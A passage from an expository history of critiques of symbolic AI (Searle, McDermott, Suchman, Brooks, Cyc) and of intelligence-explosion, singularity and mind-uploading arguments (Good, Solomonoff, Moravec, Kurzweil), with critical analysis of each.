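5. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

The characters on the slips would have meaning by Haugeland's code-breaking test. Searle could accept that they mean something to the people outside, but he denied that they mean anything to whoever or whatever is inside.

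The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system. Nobody expects a single part of Cassie to know who Bill is, and likewise the understanding might belong to the man, the rulebook and the slips together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two barely connected systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd. But the man would sincerely say in English that he knows no Chinese whichever view is right, so his saying so cannot settle the matter.

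Defenders of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols had connections with hamburgers and tables. Searle noted that they thereby concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more characters, and some of the characters he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know either fact. Cassie's program was in a similar position with its code number for green. The reply still has some force, because Searle again looked for understanding in the man alone, and the connections with hamburgers belong to the whole robot.

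In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close valves according to the rulebook. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down. Critics answer that some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator adds. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like fire or more like addition, and Searle left it to future science to say which powers of the brain matter.

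In *Scientific American* in 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the intuition behind the room. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who had proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and declares Maxwell refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but at a frequency far too low to see. A man shuffling slips of paper is likewise far slower and simpler than a brain, so his failure to notice any understanding may show little. The comparison weakens step 3 as a guide to what a large and fast system would be like, though it does not prove that programs can understand.

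If Searle's argument is sound, understanding cannot be reduced to running the right program, however complete the program is as a description. The argument would not show that there is any task a computer must fail, because step 2 grants that the answers are perfect. Nor would it show that machines cannot think. Searle held that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. Dreyfus had argued that rules could not produce the behaviour at all, so a successful program would count against his argument but not against Searle's.

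### Nilsson's four kinds of attack

Nils Nilsson, who had helped to build the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, sorted these and later criticisms in "The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis: Status and Prospects" (2007). He defended Newell and Simon against four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Nilsson's answer |
|---|---|
| Symbols mean nothing without a connection to the world | The hypothesis already requires symbols to designate things |
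| Intelligence needs processing that is not symbolic | Much of it does, and computers can do both kinds |
| The brain is not a computer | Critics have too narrow an idea of computation |
| Much intelligent behaviour is mindless, like that of ants | Simple reactions do not explain planning or reasoning |

His answer about meaning works against a common reading of Searle. A symbol can designate a door in Newell and Simon's sense only if the system using it can reach or detect the door, as a robot can. Searle would reply that the robot still understands nothing, but the hypothesis concerned intelligent action, which he had already granted.

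Nilsson conceded much more on nonsymbolic processing. He expected machines with human-level intelligence to combine symbols with other methods, especially in perception, where signals vary by degree. Whether this weakens Newell and Simon's claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence depends on what counts as a symbol system. If the term covers any program on a digital computer, including networks, the claim still stands but no longer favours symbolic AI. If it covers only systems whose symbols stand for things such as doors and hamburgers, Nilsson gave up the part of the claim about perception and skill, which Dreyfus had criticised most strongly.

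## Objections from practice and from within the laboratories, 1976 to 1998

Dreyfus and Searle criticised symbolic AI as philosophers, but Drew McDermott, who later published the Yale shooting problem with Steve Hanks, wrote symbolic AI programs himself. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that programmers fooled themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. He wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised such a researcher to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

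McDermott called such labels wishful mnemonics. One of his examples was the name "General Problem Solver" (GPS), which he thought had caused a lot of needless excitement. He suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. He ended by admitting that most AI workers were responsible people who did good work, but added that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later borrowed McDermott's term for one of the fallacies she finds in more recent thinking about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

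### Renaming the self

Some programs of the time recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking two nodes, IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming the second node gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked much more dubious. The essay *Truly Part of You* proposes replacing every suggestive name. The link might then read G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell that it was about happiness.

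The same test can be applied to a node called SELF. If a network contains IS-A(SELF, PERSON) and KNOWS(SELF, SELF), renaming might turn these into G11(G12, G13) and G14(G12, G12). The program runs exactly as before, so the name SELF had no effect on it. To find out whether G12 has anything to do with a self, one has to look for procedures that treat it differently from other nodes. Cassie's node for itself, which already had the uninformative name B1, does well on this test because the procedures that moved the robot read that node and added records to it.

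Renaming a program's symbols exposes an empty label, but it can't show that the program understands nothing. Brain cells have no English labels either, and a complete wiring diagram of a brain would look just as dubious. McDermott's "until proven innocent" allows for proof, which would have to come from what the program does.

### A logicist changes his mind

McDermott's second attack was on a project he had supported. In 1978 Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". His puddles and rolling balls belonged to this effort. The case for it, which McDermott called the logicist position, ran roughly as follows:

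1. Intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge.
2. People can and should write this knowledge down before they write the programs.
3. They need a notation with a definite meaning, and logic supplies one.
4. A program can then get much of what it needs by deduction.

In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) gave up the last step, and with it the reason for the second, because he had concluded that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who finds an empty soda cup may infer that another person drank the soda, but the premises don't guarantee this, since the soda may have been spilt. People also don't usually prove that a plan will work before they adopt it.

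McDermott's example of a paper clip shows a further difficulty. To work out whether it could serve as a key chain, a program needs facts about bending wire, the holes in keys, and keys slipping past tight places. Even if all these facts are in the same notation, logic doesn't determine which few are worth combining. A programmer could add a metatheory, a second theory about how to use the first. McDermott thought there was nothing to say about metatheories in general, and too much to say about any particular one. If a metatheory could direct the program in any way at all, he wrote, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

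The journal *Computational Intelligence* published replies to McDermott. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared him with disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, but thought him too reasonable to have turned against logic altogether. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, mostly agreed with McDermott. Doyle argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so it depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on their motives. But Doyle thought it worth specifying an agent's beliefs, preferences and plans before programming them.

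McCarthy went through the paper point by point in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He admitted that other kinds of reasoning are needed to match a formal model to the world. For example, a person can find the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing its fall, using s = ½gt², but needs common sense to choose that formula and decide what to time. He also thought Hayes's project was on the wrong track. But he bet that anyone who devised a new formalism for general common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic. He said his own group had already solved the problem posed by the gun story in two ways.

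A draft in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), makes the better reply. It considers which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction, regardless of how people make them. A person may use a mental picture to conclude that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but a machine can prove it using geometry. The draft admits that each such extension of mathematics took years of work, so it gives a reason to continue the project but not to expect results soon.

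Bobrow and Stefik (1987), two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), thought McDermott's criticism had been too mild. *Searching Beyond Reason* compares him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasoning. Bobrow and Stefik denied that anyone could write down the knowledge before deciding how a program would use it. In their experience, much of what an expert knows is missing from textbooks and comes to light only when the expert watches a "stupid" program go wrong. They would use logic only to check reasoning that some other process had found. This seems right, but it undermines only the hope of settling what a mind knows before asking how it uses that knowledge, so Reiter's axioms still stand as descriptions of what actions change.

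### The photocopier that could not see

In the same building, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman was studying what happened when people followed a plan that a machine gave them. Xerox had launched a large photocopier with an advertisement in which a figure in a white lab coat assured customers they only had to press the green button. Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that customers complained the machine was too complicated. Duguid (2013) writes in *On rereading* that somebody reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. He imagines a copier carrying an endless series of instructions, much like Dreyfus's regress of rules.

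Researchers at PARC instead gave the copier an "expert help system". It prompted the user to describe the job, selected a plan and displayed one instruction at a time. Sensors detected events such as a cover being closed. To choose the next instruction, the program worked backwards from the last step of the plan until it found a step whose preconditions held. So if a document was already in place, the program skipped the instruction to put one there.

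Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a thesis that became a book in 1987, analysed videotapes of people using this system for the first time, often in pairs. Allen Newell was one of the users in the best-known tape. Suchman divided her transcripts into four columns, two for the users and two for the machine. This is a simplified version of a case in which two people wanted four copies of a three-page document:

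| What the users did and said | What the sensors detected | What the display showed next | What the designers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| put in page one only | paper in the feeder | press Start | the whole document is loaded |
| pressed Start; one asked, "So it made four of the first?" | Start pressed | the copies have been made; remove the originals | the job is finished |
| took out page one and put in page two | paper gone, then paper back | remove the originals | the originals are still in the feeder |

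The users thought they had to repeat the procedure for each page, but the machine was designed to take all the pages at once. Their question would have alerted any human helper to the mistake, but the program had no access to it, and the message that the copies had been made seemed to confirm what they thought. By the last row, the users were waiting for the machine while it was waiting for them.

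Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The machine first had to make one loose copy that it could feed through. When a single sheet came out, they thought something had gone wrong and stopped, although they had done everything correctly.

Suchman concluded that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She used "situated action" to mean action that depends on its particular circumstances. She saw plans as resources that people use while acting, not as hidden causes of their actions. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because a traveller can also look at the terrain.

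The tapes are very good evidence that the copier had too little information to interpret what people did. A designer could have added a check for single pages, as Suchman noted, but users could have made other mistakes that the sensors didn't distinguish. The tapes support her broader claim less well. The pair with three pages held firmly to their own plan of copying one page and then the next. The plan was wrong, but it seems to be part of why they loaded page two before any instruction appeared.

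### The bee that is chasing me

At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi (1987), a program that acted without a plan. Agre had been influenced by Dreyfus's account of everyday skill. Pengi played a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin can crush a bee by kicking a block into it.

A conventional program would give every object a name, such as BEE-23 or BLOCK-213, record its position, and search for a sequence of moves. Pengi represented things by the part they played in what the penguin was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Its simulated visual system could put a marker on an approaching bee, and a network of simple circuits then selected an action. If the marked bee was in line with a block, the penguin might kick the block at it. If that bee turned away and another took up the chase, the program moved the marker to the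 new bee and used the same circuits, without having to work out afresh what to do.

Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after another term for indexical words such as "this" and "here". Perry had shown that a shopper needs a thought about himself to stop making a mess. In Pengi, the "me" is built into the connection between the marker and the penguin's movements, and there is no node for a self. Pengi also does well on McDermott's test, because a programmer could delete the long English description and the marker would still pick out the same bee and lead to the same kick.

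This saving means Pengi can't tell whether the bee chasing it now is the one that chased it a minute ago. That hardly matters in the game, but someone who owes money to one of two people at the door has to tell them apart, and any account of a person's past has to keep track of individuals.

### Robots without a central model

From 1986 Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built real robots without a central model. Shakey, the robot Nilsson had helped to build, kept a logical description of its rooms and planned from it before moving. Brooks's robots used layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a higher one might send it towards a distant place. Each layer could override the ones below, but if it failed, the lower layers kept working. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", since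 a robot that can look again doesn't need to remember where everything was.

His student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting soda cans. Its parts coordinated through their effects on the world. The arm began to reach out when the wheels stopped, and the fingers closed when something interrupted a beam of light between them. Herbert reached for a can without first having to prove, as Shakey might have, that it was still on the desk.

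In "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh asked how far this approach could go. People often act on things they can't perceive, such as a meeting next week or a can in a locked cupboard, but nobody could tell Herbert about either. Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto that recorded landmarks and used them to find its way back. She spread this map across the robot's behaviours instead of storing it centrally, but it still represented places the robot could not see. A company Brooks helped to found later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. The early models cleaned without a map, but later ones used mapping. Brooks had shown that a robot could move quickly and robustly without a central model, but not that the rest of intelligence could do without one.

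### Vera and Simon's reply

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon answered all these critics in "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation", published in *Cognitive Science* in 1993. They defined symbols as patterns that denote something, as Pengi's marker denotes a bee and a robot's sonar signal can denote a nearby wall. In their view, Pengi and Brooks's robots were therefore symbol systems, and so was a person using a photocopier. They also denied that symbolic AI required an agent to complete a plan before acting and then follow it blindly. Simon's story of the ant had already attributed much of an agent's behaviour to its surroundings.

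The same issue carried several replies. Suchman said she had never denied that people have plans, and that her question had been how they use them. William Clancey, a builder of expert systems who had adopted the situated view, argued that Vera and Simon confused an observer's description of behaviour with a mechanism in the brain, a mistake Dreyfus had illustrated with the cyclist's formula. Agre argued that Vera and Simon could translate any proposal into their own vocabulary, so the symbolic view had become a way of seeing the world rather than a hypothesis.

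Vera and Simon were right that Pengi doesn't refute the physical symbol system hypothesis. But their definition has the same drawback as the broad reading of Nilsson's defence. If Brooks's robots confirm the hypothesis as much as Shakey does, the hypothesis gives an engineer no reason to build one kind of robot rather than the other.

### The picture in the vocabulary

In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), Agre tried to explain why colleagues found it hard to see an alternative to planning. He examined *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), in which the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram popularised the idea of a plan. They observed that behaviour has parts within parts. Making breakfast, for example, includes making coffee, which includes filling the pot. They attributed this order to a plan in the head with the same structure. Agre objected that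 the order might also come from the surroundings and from habit. If the coffee is next to the pot and the cups are above it, a sleepy person may do the steps in the right order without representing the whole sequence.

Agre traced the mistake to a picture familiar from Descartes, in which an inner mind receives reports from the world, thinks about them and sends out orders. AI's vocabulary of inputs, internal representations, plans and execution preserved this picture. These terms also had an exact technical meaning and a loose everyday one. Almost anything a person does is planning in the everyday sense, so researchers could easily take ordinary life as evidence for planning in the technical sense.

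Renaming the parts of a program, as McDermott proposed, doesn't solve this problem. A programmer can call the three main parts G0034, G0035 and G0036, but if the first still builds a model of the world, the second makes a plan from it and the third carries out the plan, the design still includes an inner mind.

McCarthy had found little sign that the old philosophers influenced AI. He may have been right about what programmers read, but they could still have picked up the picture from ordinary language. Such an origin would not show that the picture is false. Most of the support for Agre's argument comes from Pengi, a program that could handle a fast, uncertain game without that arrangement.

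### A million axioms

Douglas Lenat still meant to write the knowledge down, and in 1984 he began a ten-year project called Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to enter by hand the facts that encyclopaedias leave out because their readers already know them, for example that people have to be awake to eat, or that they stop buying things when they die. Expert systems lacked such knowledge and made absurd mistakes outside their speciality. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed measles when it was given the details of a rusty car. He expected that by about the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading.

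In 1995 Lenat reported that his team had spent a person-century on Cyc and had entered about a million axioms by hand for some 100,000 concepts. Minsky had earlier guessed that a million facts would be enough for great intelligence. Cyc came close to testing that guess, though an axiom may not be quite what he meant by a fact. Cyc had not achieved great intelligence, and people were still entering most of its knowledge.

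Asked for a picture of someone smiling, Cyc could find one with the caption "a man helping his daughter take her first step". The caption doesn't mention a smile, but Cyc contained axioms that parents are pleased by their children's progress and that pleased people smile. It also divided its axioms into contexts called microtheories, so that it could represent vampires as existing in *Dracula* but not in the real world. A program still had to choose the right context, as Dreyfus had pointed out.

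The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the Cyc project in 1994 with about a hundred everyday questions. He reported that the system lacked the knowledge to deal with most of those he tried. His test was informal and covered only one version of Cyc, but there were few independent tests.

Lenat's company kept adding to Cyc and selling applications of it, and by his death in 2023 it contained tens of millions of assertions. He regarded it as unfinished rather than refuted, and argued that an advantage of its reasoning was that a person could check every step. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called the project a catastrophic failure because it needed endless hand-entered knowledge and never learned to develop on its own. The missed date is strong evidence against Lenat's forecast, though it doesn't show that a larger Cyc would also fail. But a defender who always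 asks for more axioms is no longer making a testable claim. Cyc's slow growth supports Bobrow and Stefik's 1987 remark that "it takes knowledge to add knowledge".

### Whose common sense?

In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam drew on feminist philosophers who had criticised theories of knowledge about "S knows that p" for ignoring who S was. Cyc could record that a certain person or group believed something, but a statement with no such label expressed the world as Cyc's builders believed it to be. Adam argued that this made the common sense of educated, mostly male American professionals the standard, and reduced views that disagreed with it to the opinions of particular people or groups.

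Adam made a similar argument about Newell's program Soar, which grew out of *Human Problem Solving*. The book's evidence came from a small number of technically educated young men, and she complained that their way of solving puzzles had become a theory of how everyone thinks. She also thought both projects neglected knowledge that is hard to put into sentences, including bodily skills and much of the work of caring for others.

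Adam's argument has little force against the axiom that the dead do not buy things, which is true for everyone. It matters much more for axioms about what a normal family is, what counts as work, or who can be expected to be at home during the day. Adam also identifies a gap in the evidence for Soar, but she doesn't show that a wider range of people would solve puzzles differently.

From the mid-1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years in American laboratories observing knowledge engineers, who built expert systems by interviewing specialists. In "Engineering Knowledge" (1993), she reported that they treated knowledge as a stable thing in one person's head that they could extract and put into a machine. They usually relied on what experts said and seldom watched them work. When she asked about their own work, they described writing programs and solving problems, but tended to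 leave out the meetings, messages and favours that took up much of the day. Forsythe suggested that they overlooked the same kinds of activity in other people's jobs.

Bobrow and Stefik's practice of letting an expert correct a faulty program would catch some of what an interview misses, but only what that expert noticed. Dreyfus and McDermott had asked whether a formal system could contain enough knowledge to work. Adam and Forsythe asked who had decided what knowledge it needed, a question that would remain even if the system worked.

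Forsythe saw the consequences in a project to build a computer system that would explain migraine to patients. Its designers wanted to give patients more information but took their idea of what patients needed largely from doctors. Forsythe's fieldwork found that some patients feared their headaches meant a brain tumour, a worry that doctors tended not to address. A programmer could have entered an answer in an afternoon if someone had thought to ask the patients, so the omission did not reflect a deep limit on formalisation.

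## Intelligence as a growing quantity, 1965 to 2005

The builders of Cyc and of the migraine system decided item by item what a machine should know. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, imagined a machine that would take over the design work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition only ranks the machine above people, without specifying what thinking consists of, the question Haugeland later asked.

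### The intelligence explosion

Good drew his main conclusion in a few lines. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

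He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which counts building the machine among the machine's own skills. That step is hard to deny, although making a computer also takes factories and money. Step 4 is weaker. If people at level 1 can build a machine at level 2, that machine can presumably build another at level 2, since people could. Whether it can build one at level 3 depends on how much harder that is, which the first two steps don't establish. The definition also compares the machine with individual people, but designing a computer takes thousands of them, so a machine could outdo every individual engineer and still make slower progress than the industry that built it.

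Good's argument requires only that machines can be ranked by how well they design other machines. But he also wrote as if intelligence came in amounts. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, so Good valued the ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

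Good was thinking of neural networks rather than symbolic AI. He had lectured on them at IBM in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. The human cortex, he reasoned, has about five billion neurons working at once, whereas computers might switch a million times faster but did very little at any one moment. The machine would therefore probably need millions of parts working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. It would learn from reward and punishment, as a child does, and an ordinary computer alongside it could handle "the more formalizable operations".

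Good also treated the meaning of a statement to a listener as the way it changed the probability of each possible next thought. Suppose a listener is four times as likely to think next of a cloth after hearing that the kettle is hot as after hearing that it is not. The logarithm of that ratio, log 4, is then one entry in the statement's meaning. He thought a network could learn such connections from experience, whereas programmers who translated everything into a formal language would first have to solve every problem of semantics.

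Good allowed that a machine with reliable parts might not need parallel working. His five steps would still hold in that case, since they refer to neither neurons nor symbols. The failures of GPS and Cyc are therefore not direct evidence against them. His forecast was easier to refute, because he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

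Ray Solomonoff, an American trained in physics and best known for a theory of induction, expressed the intelligence explosion in equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He took some encouragement from symbolic AI, including the BACON programs, but saw bad signs in two other projects. Newell and Simon had not managed to get GPS to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which had succeeded in several fields, could not devise good heuristics for itself. Solomonoff's equations do not cover this difficulty, because they begin when machines already equal human computer scientists.

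Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Solomonoff assumed that

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation means that money buys artificial scientists, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. He set A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size would halve the price every four years. Together the two give

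dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and for any positive R, c becomes infinite after a finite time.

| R | What a year's spending buys at the starting price | Years until c is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as many artificial scientists as there are human ones | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | a tenth as many | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | a hundredth as many | 21.5 |

A simpler equation, which Solomonoff did not use, shows the cause. Suppose that the percentage growth rate of capability, C, is proportional to C itself. Then dC/dt = kC², whose solution is C = C₀/(1 − kC₀t), where C₀ is the starting value. C becomes infinite at t = 1/(kC₀). If C starts out growing at a rate that would double it in two years, kC₀ is about 0.35 and C becomes infinite after 2.9 years. The first doubling takes 1.44 years because growth speeds up, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 2.9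 years.

For his own forecast, Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Matching the whole community would take 10,000 times as much hardware, at a cost of 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to 100 million. Spending ten million a year would then make R equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity point at about 2036. He warned that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped applying, and he claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold.

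He identified the falling price of computing as the weak point. Past declines had depended on vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies nobody had discovered yet. His second equation assumes that a year of one scientist's work always lowers the price by the same percentage. If each halving instead takes twice as much research as the last, the infinity disappears and c grows exponentially. With R at 0.1, the community would be less than four times its original size after eleven years.

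Milder diminishing returns do not remove the infinity in Solomonoff's model unless the research needed for each halving at least doubles. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that is about 14 per cent more research each time. Returns therefore diminished, but far too slowly to remove the infinity by themselves. Density is not the same as price, though, and a real expansion would also run into shortages of electricity, factories and time for experiments, which are not in the equations. Nick Bostrom later used a separate term for resistance to improvement.

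### Brains in operations per second

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" for the point beyond which superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this prediction on the steady improvement of hardware, so he needed to know how much hardware would match a brain.

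The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out an answer, which he summarised in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988). The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, each reporting a feature such as an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and got ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

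His estimate changed with his method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled first estimating one trillion in the 1970s, by counting switching operations in the brain. In the 1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume alone and got 100 trillion. Experts disagreed by far more. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons compute so much that the shortfall might be ten billionfold.

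John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, had thought that the computers of the early 1970s, which carried out about a million instructions a second, were already fast enough, and that the field needed a few Newtons and Einsteins to supply the missing theory. Moravec thought it mostly needed more computing power. He still saw a use for symbolic AI, because he expected robots to acquire animal-like skills first and then, from about 2030, to be combined with reasoning programs that the "traditional artificial intelligence industry" would have ready for sale.

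His forecast of prices was good. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030, and in 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that could perform some 80 trillion. But a count of operations does not specify a program or distinguish a faster mind from a qualitatively better one. Vinge, who made that distinction, called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight. If not, speed alone cannot produce every kind of superiority.

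The inventor Ray Kurzweil mostly ignored this distinction in his estimates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and therefore that of ten billion people at 10²⁶. He expected the machines built in a single year in the mid-2040s to perform 10³⁵, and concluded that they would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. On this scale, a solver who tries every arrangement in Newell and Simon's domino puzzle would count as more intelligent than one who sees why the puzzle is impossible.

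### Evolution and technology on one line

Kurzweil also charted the major events of history, from the beginning of life to the personal computer, in "Countdown to Singularity". Each point's horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its vertical position shows how long it was until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, with each step ten times the last. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution and technology are a single accelerating process.

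A straight line is easy to get this way. If imaginary events are placed 10 million years ago, one million, 100,000, and so on down to ten, the wait from each event to the next is always nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points lie on a straight line. Any list that gives about as many entries to the last century as to the nine centuries before it will look similar, and people tend to remember the recent past in more detail. Someone compiling such a list in 1800 would probably have produced a line heading for 1800. The biologist P. Z. Myers, among others, objected that Kurzweil had chosen events that would fit.

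Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen of other people's lists, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and one by the astronomer Carl Sagan. The events scattered around much the same line. This answers the charge that he had picked the events himself, but it does not remove a bias shared by all the compilers, who lived in the twentieth century.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had collected thirteen such lists for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He treated the milestones as equally important and measured the complexity each one added by how soon the next one followed. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that his figures can be read as a run-up to a singularity or as the first half of a logistic curve. Such a curve gets steeper until about halfway and then flattens out, like the yeast population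 in a jar. Modis preferred the logistic reading and concluded that change was already near its fastest. Kurzweil accepted that any one technology follows such a curve, but argued that a new technology takes over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

In his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compares the two curves with later events. An exponential trend predicted great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. An opponent could count the smartphone, or the type of neural network behind today's language models, which dates from 2017. Modis expected the next milestone in about 2033, but in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he counted AI as a milestone already reached and moved the next one to 2050–2052. His forecasts, like Kurzweil's, depend on what he counts as a milestone.

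Even a very close fit to past data would not show that a trend will continue. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev found that Kurzweil's events closely follow a simple curve that becomes infinite in about 2029, but he argued that the date more likely marks the start of a slowdown. World population growth has already slowed in this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation much like dC/dt = kC² to two thousand years of world population. The equation fitted well and gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The growth rate began to fall within a decade, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

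### A self that can be copied

Machines that outgrew people in this way would leave them as spectators. Moravec thought people could avoid this by moving into machines themselves. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), he imagined a patient who is awake while a robot surgeon studies a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that imitates it. The patient has a button that switches the program in and the neurons out. He presses it and notices no difference, so the surgeon removes the clump and goes on to the next. The argument is roughly:

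1. Replacing one clump with an accurate simulation leaves the patient the same person.
2. The same is true of every later clump.
3. After the last replacement, nothing is left of the brain.
4. So the patient has survived as a program.

Like researchers in symbolic AI, Moravec held that a mind's material does not matter, but the surgeon he imagines copies neurons without understanding any of the beliefs they encode. An engineer could not point to anything in the finished program like the node that Cassie uses to represent itself.

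The button is a poor test because the rest of the brain receives the same signals whether or not the patient's experience has changed, so he will report no difference. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined such a patient gradually going blind and trying to say so, while hearing his own voice announce that he can see. David Chalmers found it more plausible that experience would survive, since otherwise a rational person could be completely wrong about what he is experiencing.

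Copying raises a different problem. Suppose a machine scans a woman, takes her apart, and sends her pattern to receivers in Paris and Rome. If both people who arrive are identical with her, they must be identical with each other, yet only one of them is in Paris. Mind Matters (2025) makes the same objection with three copies of a man called Smith.

Moravec answered that a person is like a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it, and it survives until the last copy is gone. He called this view pattern identity and contrasted it with body identity, which ties a person to a particular body. On this view, there is one person in two places when the copy arrives. No person would be lost if one of the two were destroyed immediately, but destroying one after they had lived separately for a year would be murder.

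This works for messages because a message has no point of view. Suppose each woman thinks "I am the one they are about to destroy". Their brains are in the same state, but only one of them is right. As with Perry's shopper, it matters who has the belief, and the pattern doesn't specify who that is. Moravec's defenders have a better answer in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit accepted that the woman cannot be identical with both copies, but argued that identity is not what matters in survival. If both remember her life and carry on her plans, she has most of what she could reasonably want. This argument defends the wish to be copied but gives up the claim that the copy is the same person.

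Moravec expected people to merge their memories and swap skills until "the very concept of *you*" became fuzzy. He asked whether a pattern written down in a book, with nobody running it, would already have experiences, but chose not to pursue the question. He also admitted that his reductionism had ended in a kind of dualism, since the mind could now leave the body. An essay in The New Atlantis compares uploading to the way a voodoo priest imprisons a soul in a doll.

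### Information without a body

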